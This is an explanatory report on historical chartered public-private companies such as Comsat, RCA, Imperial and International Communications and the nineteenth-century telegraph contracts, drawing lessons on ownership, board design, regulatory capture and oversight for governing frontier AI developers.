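# Lessons from chartered public-private companies for governing frontier AI development

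## What is a public-private chartered company, and why is it discussed for frontier AI?

A public-private chartered company is a privately owned company whose purpose, powers, ownership or board a government partly sets, through a statute, a charter or a formal agreement. Private investors fund it and expect a return. The company gets something hard to get without the state, such as a monopoly or a rocket launch, and takes on duties that an ordinary business would not. Colonial powers chartered the first companies for overseas trade and exploration (Hadfield 2026, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*). In the twentieth century, governments turned to similar arrangements for telegraph cables, radio, telephones and satellites, which were commercial businesses that armies and diplomats also depended on. The idea is now discussed for frontier AI developers, the companies that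 train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

*Congressional or Federal Charters* (Kosar, 2013) defines a charter, in the strict sense used in US federal law, as a federal statute that establishes a corporation. The statute typically sets the corporation's name, purposes, duration, governance structure and powers, and the government's powers of oversight. Unlike the states, the federal government has no general incorporation law, so each government corporation needs its own Act of Congress (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Government Corporations*).

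States and towns once granted many charters that expired unless renewed. Congress now usually grants "perpetual succession", and Kosar points out that such a corporation continues, effective or not, until a new law abolishes it, which seldom happens. A government that wants a chance to renegotiate therefore has to write one into the original charter.

### Between the regulated firm and the state agency

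The Congressional Research Service's *The Quasi Government* (2011) places mixed public and private bodies on a spectrum according to their distance from the executive branch. A government agency is at one end, run by officials and subject to general laws such as those on freedom of information. An ordinary regulated firm is at the other. A drug maker, for example, must obey many rules, but its shareholders choose the whole board and it can leave the drug business.

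Chartered companies fall between private firms and government agencies. Congress designed Fannie Mae, the mortgage finance company, to be owned by private investors, who would elect most of its board. It also gave the company benefits that its competitors lacked and restricted its lines of business in return. Unlike ordinary regulation, a charter lets the government shape how the firm itself is organized. In *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (1965), the economist Levin observed that the statute founding the satellite company Comsat "attempts to tailor the corporation's internal organization" to define the goals that managers should pursue.

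US law partly settles how much control the government can have over a company before the company becomes part of the state. In *Michael A. Lebron, Petitioner v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued Amtrak, the passenger railway, for refusing his political billboard. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a corporation is part of the government for purposes of the First Amendment if the government creates it by special law, does so to further governmental objectives, and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. This applied to Amtrak even though its statute declared that it was not "an agency or establishment" of the government. Comsat's statute has the same disclaimer, but the President appointed only three of its fifteen directors. If Congress created an AI company by special law and let the President name most of the board, that company would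 probably owe its users the free-speech protections that a government owes its citizens.

### Five cases, one charter

The Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, is the clearest example. The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* authorised a company "for profit" to be the American participant in a global satellite system. The Congressional Research Service treats this as a turning point because, through the 1950s, a body that Congress set up for a public purpose was most likely to be an ordinary agency. Of the five organisations described here, only Comsat had a charter in the strict sense, and it only just qualifies because, after the Act authorised the company, incorporators appointed by the President still had to file its articles under District of Columbia law.

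The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed at the US government's urging and nearly received a charter, but no statute backed it. In 1919 US Navy officers persuaded General Electric to stop negotiating the sale of its powerful long-distance transmitters to the British Marconi company. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes how the Navy and General Electric then drafted a charter under which the Navy would urge Congress to grant a new company an American monopoly in low-frequency radio. The Secretary of the Navy, Josephus Daniels, hesitated to sign what looked like a monopoly, and General Electric went ahead without him, incorporating RCA in Delaware that October. RCA's own articles still followed the government's wishes by keeping foreigners off the board and limiting their votes to 20 percent of the stock.

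Britain and its dominions created a similar arrangement by merger. Beam wireless, a cheap new form of long-distance radio, was competing with submarine telegraph cables, and a conference of Commonwealth governments in 1928 recommended putting both under one private operator. The operator, Imperial and International Communications, was incorporated on 8 April 1929. Representatives of the companies and governments signed or initialled the main agreements only on 29 May, the Postmaster-General told Parliament (Hansard, 1929). The governments handed over cables of their own, and the Post Office leased out its wireless stations, for 25 years according to Grace's Guide. In return, the British government approved two directors, including the chairman, and the company had to consult an advisory committee of governments on policy, according to the official history *British Commonwealth Telecommunications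 System*. The chairman called the company an "Imperial public utility company" (Taranaki Daily News, *Empire Communications*, 1929).

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) is a looser example of a chartered company, because its public duties came mostly from regulators. It was a regulated monopoly, a company that a government allows to be the only supplier in return for accepting price controls and service obligations. Railways had operated under the same arrangement. The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States as Appellee*, filed in a dispute over passenger trains, refers to a century of federal regulation and to the "monopoly status" the railways received in exchange. Levin found that in the early 1960s AT&T dominated domestic telephony and held a virtual monopoly on international voice calls, while eight rivals were largely confined to telegraph and similar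 traffic.

AT&T was also a common carrier, which means it had to carry anyone's messages on fair and equal terms, usually at regulated prices. Congress put Comsat under the same duty. Levin called Comsat a "common carrier's common carrier" because its main customers were to be the telephone and telegraph companies.

Governments founded Intelsat by agreement in 1964 as an international organisation to own the global satellite system, and it became a company only in 2001. It is relevant here because Comsat, its US member and first manager, was a company. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how members invested capital, paid for the service and voted in proportion to their use of it, which initially gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes.

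| Organisation | Dates | Owner | Privilege received | Duty owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA | 1919–1986 | General Electric and former American Marconi shareholders at first | Navy help in keeping the transmitters out of British hands | American directors and officers; limits on foreign votes |
| Imperial and International Communications | From 1929; later Cable and Wireless Ltd | The merged cable and wireless companies | Government cables and a lease of Post Office wireless stations | Consult governments on policy; submit rate increases to their committee |
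| AT&T | Under federal communications regulation from 1934; broken up in 1984 | Private shareholders | Near-monopoly of voice telephony | Carry all messages on fair terms at regulated prices |
| Comsat | Authorised in 1962 | Communications carriers (up to half) and other investors | The US role in the global satellite system; government launches at cost | Global coverage; equal access for all authorised users |
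| Intelsat | 1964–2001, then private | Its members, with Comsat the largest | Near-monopoly of international satellite links for over a decade | One global system open to all states |

The companies' privileges came from very different sources. RCA's virtual monopoly of American long-distance radio rested on General Electric's patents and equipment, so the Navy had fairly little to withhold once the company existed. Comsat, by contrast, needed NASA to put its satellites into orbit.

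### Four tests

Whether these arrangements worked depends on their purpose. The governments had several aims at once, and four of them matter most for AI.

The most basic test of a chartered company is whether it does what its founding document requires, even when that loses money. Comsat's statute is specific enough to check, since it calls for global coverage at the earliest practicable date, with care for less developed countries. The evidence of success on this test is therefore links to poor countries rather than dividends. A company fails if it drifts from its mission. Kosar reports accusations that long-lived chartered bodies moved into businesses outside their charters and built networks of influence to protect themselves from abolition.

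Security duties are harder to judge from outside because much of the evidence is secret. They include preventing foreign owners from gaining control, making the system available to the government in an emergency and protecting sensitive information. To pass, there should be some evidence that the company performed the duty and that someone independent could check, since an unchecked promise is at best unproven. A company can also fail by cooperating too readily, for instance by handing over customers' messages without lawful authority.

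A regulator or board is captured when it serves the interests it was meant to restrain. Comsat was exposed to this risk from the start. The carriers could own up to half of its shares and elect six of its directors, and they were also its customers and, through their cables, its competitors. Levin records that the Act's fiercest critics predicted it would become a vehicle for "subterfuge and sham". The best evidence against capture is a decision that denied the strongest party something it wanted. A lack of conflict on the board proves little, because the minutes of a captured board look much like those of a board with nothing to dispute. Politicians can also capture such bodies. The Congressional Research Service warns that bodies set at arm's length from government may still be highly political.

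A chartered company succeeds at innovation if useful technology reaches people sooner or more cheaply than it would under the likely alternative, and fails if it uses its protected position to hold back technology that threatens equipment it already owns. Intelsat covered every continent by 1969, five years after its founding. According to Forethought, US officials expected that without Intelsat, AT&T would have built a monopoly using medium-altitude satellites and serving only developed countries. Speed alone is a poor measure of innovation. Levin thought the American policy of rapid growth tended to mean building satellites faster than demand for circuits justified.

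Doing well on one test can make a company do worse on another. Levin saw two such conflicts in Comsat's design before the company had launched anything. Serving poor countries could raise prices for everyone else, and the quickest way to build the system might not be the best way to preserve competition. A single grade for each company would therefore hide most of what is useful in its history.

### Why the question arises now

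Roughly five private companies are developing frontier AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Their systems have military and economic importance, but governments see little of the work. Hadfield stresses that trade secrets and confidentiality agreements hide how the most advanced models are made. Regulators can buy a car and take it apart, but public researchers cannot reproduce the largest models in their own laboratories. Yet it is still unknown whether such models will favour attackers in cybersecurity or help people make chemical and biological weapons. People looking for precedents often choose the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought argues that satellites are a neglected comparison, because advanced AI will probably serve mostly commercial purposes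 while also mattering strategically. This combination is a reason to study chartered companies, but it does not by itself justify adopting the same model for AI.

The other reason is political. On 5 June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had also shown interest in public stakes, as PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) noted. By July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly suggested a 5 percent stake in each leading company for US sovereign funds, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, citing the Financial Times. Owning shares is separate from having control, however.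 Comsat's statute let the President appoint three directors but reserved no shares for the government, whereas a 5 percent holding without special rights would bring income and very little control. Other proposals concern oversight instead of ownership. OpenAI wrote in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would have the government authorise private certifiers and protect developers who opt in from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. His plan follows the old practice of granting a privilege in return for a duty, but lets developers decline the exchange.

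## What did governments demand of telegraph and radio companies?

The US government owned the country's first telegraph line. Congress gave Samuel Morse $30,000 in 1843 to build it between Washington and Baltimore, and federal departments ran it until 1847, when it was sold to a private company. *Postal Enterprise* (Kielbowicz, 2000) attributes the sale mostly to the Post Office's deficit and to the line being too short to cover its costs. Almost every other country ran the telegraph as a branch of the mail. American officials instead had to bargain with private companies, as did anyone, British or American, who wanted a cable under the Atlantic.

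### Paying only for lines that worked

In 1856 the American businessman Cyrus Field asked the British government to support a cable from Ireland to Newfoundland. *The Story of the Atlantic Telegraph*, by his brother Henry Field, prints the Treasury's reply of 20 November. The Treasury offered £14,000 a year for carrying official messages, which was 4 percent of the £350,000 the promoters expected to spend. Payment would start when the line was complete and continue only while it worked. Once profits could support a 6 percent dividend, the sum would fall to £10,000 a year for 25 years. If official messages cost more at ordinary prices than the fixed payment, the Treasury would pay the difference. It also promised ships to survey the sea floor and said it would look favourably on requests for help in laying the cable.

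In return, British government messages would go ahead of all others, except that the US government could have equal priority if it made a similar deal. The company also needed the Treasury's consent to set or raise its prices.

The US Congress authorised a matching contract on 3 March 1857. It offered up to two ships and $70,000 a year, falling to $50,000 once the company reached the same 6 percent dividend. Both ends of the cable were to be on British soil, which left Americans dependent on British goodwill. The Act therefore required that the US government and its citizens could use the cable on the same terms as the British "for all time". The two governments would jointly set prices for the public, and Congress could end the contract after ten years with a year's notice.

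Neither government asked for a seat on the board, which consisted mainly of bankers and merchants from London and Liverpool. The terms also included no independent check of the cable's design, even though two of the company's experts, Whitehouse and Thomson, had argued publicly about how signals travel through long cables before joining the company. The cable failed in September 1858 after a month of fitful service, and the argument resumed, according to *Imperial Science* (2021). Because the subsidies depended on a working line, shareholders rather than taxpayers bore most of the loss, but the contract did not make failure less likely.

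The U.S. Congress used the same method on land. Under *An Act to facilitate Communication between the Atlantic and Pacific States*, of 16 June 1860, the Treasury invited sealed bids for a telegraph line from Missouri to San Francisco. The lowest responsible bidder would receive at most $40,000 a year for ten years, and had two years from the end of July to build the line. The government would sign no contract until the line was operating, and would stop paying if the contractor stopped complying. The builder could also use unoccupied public land, including up to a quarter-section (160 acres) for each repair station.

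The duties were more detailed than those for the Atlantic cable. Official messages had priority, and three scientific bodies, including the Smithsonian Institution, could use the line for free for their work. Everyone else was entitled to service at no more than three dollars for ten words. The company had to send messages impartially in the order it received them, including those from other telegraph companies. This is much of what lawyers now mean by common carriage. Congress gave the builder no exclusive right and kept the power to amend the Act at any time.

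The transcontinental telegraph line was completed in 1861, well before the deadline. The 1860 Act worked very well as a way to buy a specific result at a known price. It offered much less protection against a company buying up its competitors, which happened next.

### The purchase option of 1866

In 1866 Western Union absorbed its two main rivals and came close to monopolising the American telegraph. Members of Congress proposed promoting competition, regulating prices or buying Western Union's lines. Wolff's *The Telegraph Act of 1866* describes the debate as a bold response to a monopoly larger than any Americans had seen, though the resulting law was a compromise.

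That law was the U.S. Congress's *An Act to aid in the Construction of Telegraph Lines*, usually known as the Post Roads Act. Any telegraph company organised under state law could build along the country's post roads (the official mail routes), across public land and over navigable waters. It could take timber and stone from public land and claim up to 40 acres for a station. Before using any of these rights, the company had to file a written acceptance of the Act's obligations:

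- Government messages had priority over all other business, at rates that the Postmaster General set every year.
- The company could not transfer its rights under the Act to anyone else.
- After five years, the United States could buy all the lines and property of any company that had accepted. Five appraisers would set the price. The Postmaster General and the company would each choose two, and those four would choose the fifth.

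Western Union accepted the Act, and the courts then enforced it quite vigorously, at first to the company's benefit. In 1877 the Supreme Court stopped Florida from shielding a local telegraph company against competition from Western Union. In 1895 the Court applied the same principle against Western Union, holding that a railway on a post road could not agree to keep out a telegraph company that had accepted the Act. The case concerned one of Western Union's railway contracts, signed less than three months after the Act passed. The ruling mattered because such exclusive deals had been an important barrier to Western Union's competitors, but it came almost thirty years after the Act passed.

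The government never used the purchase option, although many politicians wanted a government telegraph. Kielbowicz reports that members of Congress introduced at least a hundred bills for one before 1900, and that committees endorsed government participation at least twelve times between 1870 and 1896. Most postmasters general after 1870 supported the idea, and Britain had nationalised its telegraphs by then. The Post Office ran the American wires for a year from 1918, but under a wartime law that gave it temporary control and required it to compensate the owners. It raised telephone charges and faced strikes, and the public showed little regret when it handed the wires back.

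The evidence suggests that the government's option to buy Western Union did little to restrain the company. Western Union gave commercial customers large discounts and charged individuals so much that social messages made up less than 5 percent of its traffic. It also gave free telegrams to lawmakers, who would have had to vote for any purchase. A threat to buy works only if the company expects the government to find the money, and Congress would have had to fund a national network all at once, at a price that the company's appraisers had helped to set. Wolff is more positive, arguing that Western Union acknowledged a federal interest in the telegraph's public purpose by accepting the Act. That may be right about the law and politics of the period, but there is less sign of it in the company's prices.

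The discounted rate for official telegrams lasted much longer than the campaign for public ownership. *Governmental Policy and the Domestic Telegraph Industry* (Goldin, 1947) found that the government still paid 20 percent less than commercial customers, while Western Union's equipment was ageing and its solvency was in doubt. Congress repealed the 1866 Act's main provisions in July 1947. The purpose was to end the discount, according to the House report *Telegraph. Repealing post roads act of 1866, as amended* (Hall, 1947). The US Code (2018) shows that the same repeal ended the government's option to buy the lines, which had first become available 76 years earlier.

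### RCA and the charter it did without

The telegraph laws had barely addressed who owned the companies, but ownership was the Navy's main concern with radio. The American Marconi company ran the chief commercial stations in the United States. It acknowledged in a statement to shareholders in Wireless Age (1919) that two of its directors, Guglielmo Marconi and Godfrey Isaacs, were also officers of its British parent.

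British Marconi wanted exclusive use of General Electric's Alexanderson alternator, then the best transmitter for sending radio signals across oceans. It had offered just over $3 million for 24 alternators, and later another $1 million towards development costs. Two naval officers, Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, persuaded General Electric not to sell, arguing that the sale would guarantee Britain a monopoly of world communications. According to Howeth, Bullard also told Owen Young, the director leading the talks for General Electric, that President Wilson was personally concerned. Without the sale, General Electric had an expensive invention and no buyer, which led to the plan for a new American company.

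Without a signed charter, General Electric lost its promise of a legal monopoly. The government also lost, because Navy officers had expected the chartered company to hold the radio patents and license them freely to reputable manufacturers. The company that General Electric later incorporated by itself had no duty to do so.

The limits on foreign directors and foreign votes survived because General Electric put them into RCA's articles of incorporation, which also required foreigners' stock to carry the words "Foreign Share Certificate". General Electric also bought the British interest in American Marconi, 364,826 shares, in September 1919. The sellers were reluctant and agreed mainly because they believed Congress might soon legislate against foreign control of radio stations, so the government got what it wanted on this point without passing a law.

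#### An officer at the board table

A further article allowed the government to take part in running the company only as far as "the directors might vote advisable". In January 1920 the directors invited President Wilson to nominate a naval officer to present the government's views at meetings of directors and stockholders. Wilson chose Bullard, who attended 29 of the next 32 meetings. RCA's *Annual Report of the Directors* (1922) does not list him as a board member, which suggests that he could speak but not vote.

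A serious dispute over vacuum tubes arose despite his presence. The three-element tube was essential to modern radio, but different companies owned the patents on its parts, so none could legally make it without the others' agreement. In January 1920 the Navy urged General Electric and AT&T to settle the matter for the public good, and they did so in July. For over two years General Electric was the only company that could legally make the tubes for public sale, and RCA became the only seller.

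RCA then refused to sell tubes to competing radio operators, and sold them to shipowners only if they took its equipment or maintenance service. The Navy objected by letter, as any other customer might. Hooper complained to Young in December 1920 that a few people at RCA were determined to build a monopoly, and Young asked for patience. In January Hooper warned that the Navy might withdraw from its agreements, and in April the Navy complained formally to General Electric and AT&T. RCA responded with implied threats to sue people who used tubes commercially in other companies' sets. Its board relaxed the policy only in April 1922, and still restricted how buyers could use the tubes.

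#### The patent pool

There was a good argument for pooling the patents. Young later told the Senate that no company had owned enough of them to make a complete radio system, which led to "a complete stalemate". RCA and General Electric opened their patents to each other in 1919. AT&T joined in 1920, buying $2.5 million of RCA stock, and United Fruit and Westinghouse followed in 1921. General Electric then made 60 percent of the equipment and Westinghouse made 40 percent, and RCA sold it.

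The pool ended the stalemate for its members but left outsiders worse off, since they now faced one owner with nearly all the patents. Hooper, who still favoured a monopoly, had asked Young to get the government's official agreement before letting Westinghouse in. Young said he would, but had not done so when Westinghouse joined. In December 1921 Young wrote that he did not know which department was entitled to speak for the government on radio. The Secretary of the Navy replied that President Theodore Roosevelt had given the Navy that responsibility in 1904. Young's remark was convenient for RCA, but it was reasonable, because several departments were dealing with radio and their policies often conflicted.

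The Navy had more than 140 patents of its own, which it would license to any American company that licensed its patents to the Navy in return. RCA refused the exchange. The government then tried to support a competitor, the Federal Telegraph Company, by returning patents that Federal needed for a contract to build stations in China. By this time Hooper was telling a senator that monopoly "restricts the development of the art", a change from his position in 1919. But Federal was short of money, and in September 1922 it formed a joint company with RCA for the Chinese stations, in which RCA owned 70 percent.

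#### From the Trade Commission to the courts

The broadcasting boom drew public attention to the problem. Americans bought 100,000 receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923. RCA could not meet the demand, but it sued other manufacturers for infringing its patents, and the House of Representatives asked for an investigation. The Federal Trade Commission (1924) examined patents, traffic agreements and sales practices in a report dated 1 December 1923. It concluded that RCA had a virtual monopoly of the industry, as Time's *A Radio Monopoly?* reported. The magazine Radio Broadcast reported that RCA controlled about 2,000 patents. The Commission then filed a formal complaint accusing RCA and seven other companies of trying to keep control after the existing patents ran out, according to Time's *Radio Monopoly?*.

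In 1930 the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit to break up the arrangement. RCA also risked losing its broadcasting licences. Time's *RPA v. RCA* describes the president of NBC, an RCA subsidiary, pleading with a commission that could revoke the licences of seven stations, with $17 million of unfulfilled contracts at stake. NBC kept the stations. Closing a large part of national broadcasting to punish a patent policy would have hurt listeners as much as RCA, so this power had the same weakness as the option to buy Western Union.

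On 21 November 1932, the companies settled through a consent decree, an agreement that a court makes binding. General Electric had to give up half of its RCA shares within three months and the rest within three years. In the first round, it distributed about 4.8 million shares to its own shareholders. Westinghouse also had to give up its RCA shares, and the members of the pool could no longer license their patents exclusively to one another. RCA became an independent company.

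RCA achieved what the Navy had wanted it for. Howeth considers that it ended foreign domination of American radio communications, and RCA's *A Quarter-Century of Radio Progress* (1944) counted more than 50 direct circuits to other countries. Its record on access for competitors is poor. Howeth, writing an official Navy history and so hardly neutral, estimates that RCA's patent tactics cost its stockholders and the public millions of dollars. He adds that the fairer licensing it adopted in 1927 would have served everyone better from the start. The two results closely match what the articles of incorporation required. The articles included the nationality rules, which held, but not open licensing, which the Navy's officers had only expected. It took thirteen years and a federal lawsuit to break the patent pool. The articles also didn't protect the privacy of messages, which mattered later,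 when RCA secretly supplied telegrams to US intelligence.

### Imperial and International Communications

Britain and its dominions put much more of their bargain in writing. The Post Office's beam wireless services, which opened from 1926, took so much traffic from the cable companies that the companies talked of winding up. Military planners wanted to keep the cables because an enemy could intercept radio much more easily. The 1928 conference recommended a merger rather than a direct subsidy, so that income from radio would help to keep the cables open, which meant that customers paid for a military reserve through the price of their telegrams.

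A merged company would have little competition within the Empire, so the conference also set a rule for its profits. It fixed a "standard revenue" of £1,865,000 a year after costs, or about 6 percent on capital of £30 million. The company could keep half of anything it earned above that, and the other half had to go towards lower rates or other purposes that the governments' advisory committee approved. Keeping half gave the company a reason to continue cutting costs after it reached the standard. A strict cap would have removed that reason, though people often describe the rule as a cap on profits.

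The rule was well designed, but trade collapsed soon after the merger. For most of the 1930s the company earned far less than the standard revenue, so there was no excess to share. The advisory committee's role in rate increases and the British government's approval of two directors did not depend on the company's earnings. Both were terms of the settlement, whereas RCA's board had invited its naval officer and could have stopped inviting him. The British government could also take control of the system in a war or other emergency.

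In 1938 the British government became a shareholder. It received 2.6 million of the company's 30 million shares in exchange for ownership of the beam stations, which the company had been renting for £250,000 a year. As part of the same settlement, the company, by now called Cable and Wireless, introduced a maximum rate of one shilling and threepence a word throughout the Empire. The government's holding of less than 9 percent was too small to control shareholder votes, and its influence still came from the agreement and the committee. The shares mainly replaced a fixed rent with a stake in profits.

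Private ownership ended soon after the Second World War, although Cable and Wireless had not broken its agreement. The dominions wanted national systems and control of their own external communications, which a single private company serving all the partner governments could not provide. In 1945 a Commonwealth conference recommended that each government take over the services in its territory. Parliament passed the Cable and Wireless Act in 1946, and on 1 January 1947 the Treasury acquired the remaining shares, with compensation for their owners.

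## How did Congress design Comsat?

Before 1961, AT&T looked likely to own the American part of any satellite telephone system. Levin reports that AT&T wanted to start with thirty satellites in polar orbits about 7,000 miles up. The Eisenhower administration had left research on communications satellites to private money, and expected AT&T to provide it. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Edward C. Welsh* (1984), Welsh, who ran the staff of President Kennedy's National Aeronautics and Space Council, recalls that his office objected that one company would get a monopoly without any provision for regulating it. He says the office recommended in March 1961 that the government pay for the research instead, and that Kennedy asked Congress for another $50 million in May.

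Few people expected more than one satellite system, so Congress was choosing the owner of a monopoly. Levin calculated that a single satellite fixed above the Atlantic could add as much capacity as all the world's overseas telephone channels had in 1962, and early estimates put the cost of a global system at $400 million to $500 million.

Federal agencies had different views on what the satellite system was for and who should own it. The Defense Department saw it as a potential military resource, and the State Department saw it as a way to speed up growth in poorer countries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated telephone and telegraph companies, thought of it as a "cable in the sky" and wanted the existing international carriers to own it. The Justice Department wanted ownership open to every interested carrier and equipment maker.

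They also disagreed about the ground stations that would connect satellites to the telephone network. The proceedings of NASA's *Conference on the Law of Space and of Satellite Communications* (1964) trace this dispute through the drafts. The administration's bill gave the stations to the new company. AT&T objected that the stations were an integral part of the carriers' networks, and the House version directed the FCC to encourage carriers to build them. The Defense Department preferred a unified system, and the Justice Department warned that carriers with expensive stations might resist better satellites that made the stations obsolete. The final Act required the FCC to decide each case between the company and the carriers "without preference to either".

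### Who should own it?

AT&T supported a company owned jointly by the international carriers, and it would probably have dominated that company. It never formally asked Congress for sole ownership. Senator Robert Kerr of Oklahoma introduced a bill for a carrier-owned company. As Welsh remembered it, the carrier with the most business would have held the most stock, at a million dollars a share.

President Kennedy sent Congress his own bill on 7 February 1962. In his *Letter to the President of the Senate*, Kennedy (1962) found some merit in one argument for the carriers. Regulators let a carrier charge enough to earn a return on its investments, known as its rate base. If the carriers could count the satellites in their rate bases, they could spread the early losses over all their customers and keep satellite prices down. But Kennedy called the system "a government-created monopoly" and would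 not shut out other investors, so his bill had two classes of stock. Anyone could buy the first, which carried votes and dividends. Only carriers could buy the second, which carried neither but counted towards their rate bases.

Senators Wayne Morse of Oregon and Estes Kefauver of Tennessee wanted the government to own the satellite system. They had a strong case because taxpayers had financed the rockets and much of the research. Levin added that public ownership would avoid the carriers' conflict of interest. A government system could also bear early losses more easily.

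Nicholas Katzenbach, the Deputy Attorney General, replied in July that the communications companies had most of the expertise, so they would dominate the system as contractors if they didn't own it. This was a good argument about who would run the satellites, but it didn't remove the conflict of interest, and a government that owned the system could at least have changed contractors. Levin thought the rejection of public ownership rested largely on factual assumptions that remained in dispute to the end, including the assumption that only private ownership would be fast enough.

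According to the Senate history *Turning point*, ten Democratic senators opposed the bill, and the debate ran on and off from mid-June into August. Time's *The Congress* reported that the Senate voted 63 to 27 to end their filibuster, three votes more than it needed. The Senate had not limited debate this way since 1927. Morse's alternative, a government-owned authority, had much less support, and the Senate set it aside by 73 votes to 13 on 15 August, according to Voteview's *87th Congress > Senate > Vote 327* (1962). Voteview's *87th Congress > House > Vote 194* (1962) records that the House accepted the Senate's version by 372 to 10 on 27 August. Kennedy signed it four days later.

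The compromise combined all three positions by letting the carriers and the public own shares and the President choose a few directors. Lee Loevinger, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, believed the presidential directors were his idea. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Lee Loevinger* (1985), he recalled suggesting them to Katzenbach when the bill was close to an impasse in the Senate, and thought the suggestion did as much as any other factor to break the deadlock.

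Welsh, however, said that the idea came from Kerr. Welsh said he had testified against it because it left unclear whether the company was private. *The Communications Satellite Corporation* (Schrader, 1965) credits Katzenbach with the whole mixed scheme. The two interviews took place more than twenty years after the events, and Loevinger warned that such memories are unreliable. Presidential directors probably made the bill easier for undecided senators to accept, but they did not win over the ten opponents, and the Senate had to vote to end their debate.

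### The mission

In Section 102 of the Act, Congress asked the company to provide early global coverage, attention to less developed countries, equal access for users, efficient use of radio frequencies, and prices that passed on the savings from the new technology. Congress also set two goals that were demanding for a monopoly: buying equipment competitively and strengthening competition in communications generally.

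The same section allows additional satellite systems for "unique governmental needs" or where the national interest requires them, so Congress did not make that monopoly exclusive by law.

The duty to poorer countries could be enforced. If the Secretary of State advised that a link to a particular foreign country was in the national interest, the FCC had to begin proceedings to require the company and the carriers to open it. This was much stronger than a general promise of "care and attention", but it depended on American foreign policy rather than a request from the country concerned.

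Congress provided no money for unprofitable links. Levin thought the best policy was to charge customers on each route only the extra cost of serving it, and to cover the shared cost of the satellites with a subsidy from the participating governments. But supporters of the Act had promised that a private company would save taxpayers money, which made a subsidy politically very difficult. Comsat therefore had to recover the shared costs from its customers. Levin expected Comsat would have to charge least where cheap cables or microwave links were available, and more where customers had no good alternative. Those customers included some of the developing countries the Act was supposed to help.

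### The board

Section 303 required all fifteen directors to be US citizens. Each year the carriers elected six of them and the other stockholders elected another six. The President appointed the remaining three, with the Senate's consent, to staggered three-year terms. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could not fill all six of the carriers' seats by itself.

Cumulative voting let stockholders concentrate their votes on a few candidates, which helps minorities win seats. Schrader pointed out that two large carriers could still fill all six carrier seats. He expected the presidential directors to hold the balance of power. They would hold it whenever the two elected groups voted as opposing blocs, since either group needed only two more votes for a majority. But if the carriers won over two of the public stockholders' directors, they would not need the President's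 appointees.

Congress said almost nothing in the Act about the purpose of the presidential directors. It set no qualifications for them, gave them no separate powers and did not require them to report to anyone. The Attorney General advised that they held private offices and were not officers of the United States. Victor Rosenblum, a law professor who spoke at the NASA conference, thought it naive to expect them to be loyal mainly to anyone but the President. Loevinger said he had not had any particular kind of person in mind and that no one could predict whom a President would choose.

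To inform the government more directly, an earlier draft let the President designate an official who could read all the company's books and correspondence and attend any board meeting. This official would have resembled Admiral Bullard at RCA, but with a legal right to the company's files. The carriers objected, and Welsh recalled that Kerr almost shouted about spies for the White House. Congress removed the clause. The government got three votes on the board, but no one inside the company had the stated job of keeping it informed.

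Comsat's articles of incorporation added a conflict-of-interest rule. When the board considered a contract with another firm, any director who was an officer or employee of that firm had to disclose this and stay out of the discussion and the vote. The rule would have covered the sale of a satellite by AT&T to Comsat, but not wider decisions that affected AT&T just as much, such as how hard Comsat should compete with cables.

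### The shares

Under section 304, carriers needed the FCC's permission to buy from their half of the shares, and no other investor could own more than 10 percent of the company. Individual carriers had no similar limit, but the FCC could force one carrier to sell shares to another at a fair price.

Foreigners could own up to 20 percent of the shares that carriers did not hold. If the carriers bought their full half, foreigners could own at most a tenth of the company, half the limit at RCA.

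Congress capped the initial share price at $100 and asked the company to sell the stock as widely as possible. Welsh's group had first proposed $1,000, to keep people with little money away from a speculative investment, but Kennedy wanted a much lower price. The Act also dropped the separate class of stock that Kennedy had proposed for carriers. Carriers' voting shares now paid dividends but did not count towards their rate bases, although some non-voting securities, such as bonds, could.

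Carriers could elect all six of their directors without buying all the shares reserved for them. Bennett Boskey, a lawyer at the NASA conference, reported that this reading surprised and dismayed some senators who had supported the Act.

### Oversight from outside

The President approved the original articles of incorporation, but the Act gave him no specific power over later changes. He also had to review the programme, coordinate the agencies involved and make sure the system was available for government use.

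NASA advised on technical matters and had to launch satellites at cost, but Levin noted that Congress had not settled what "cost" included. NASA might charge only for the rocket and launch, or also recover part of what it had spent on development. It also had to launch satellites for any operational system that the FCC approved, even one NASA had advised against, so it could not use its control of launches to influence the design.

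That power went to the FCC, which had the longest list of duties. It regulated prices, approved the technical design of the system, licensed ground stations and ensured competition among suppliers. Comsat also needed the FCC's approval to borrow money or to issue shares after the first sale. As early as July 1963, the FCC approved a $600,000 loan but restricted $500,000 of it to research and design. Schrader reports that Comsat accused the FCC of taking over management's job.

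There were good reasons to doubt that the FCC could do all this well. In March 1962, a management consultancy had found that the FCC's common carrier bureau lacked the resources to meet its responsibilities. Levin pointed out that the FCC had never taken away a carrier's licence to force the use of better technology. Loevinger recalled that antitrust lawyers of the time generally considered monopoly regulation "something between ineffective and sham", and that he had distrusted the FCC in particular after several scandals there.

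Section 402 required Comsat to tell the State Department about business negotiations with foreign governments and companies, and the department would advise the company on foreign policy. Senator Albert Gore wanted the department to conduct or supervise all foreign agreements, but the Senate rejected his amendment by 56 votes to 19, according to Voteview's *87th Congress > Senate > Vote 315* (1962). Comsat kept its own negotiators, although another clause let the President supervise its foreign relationships.

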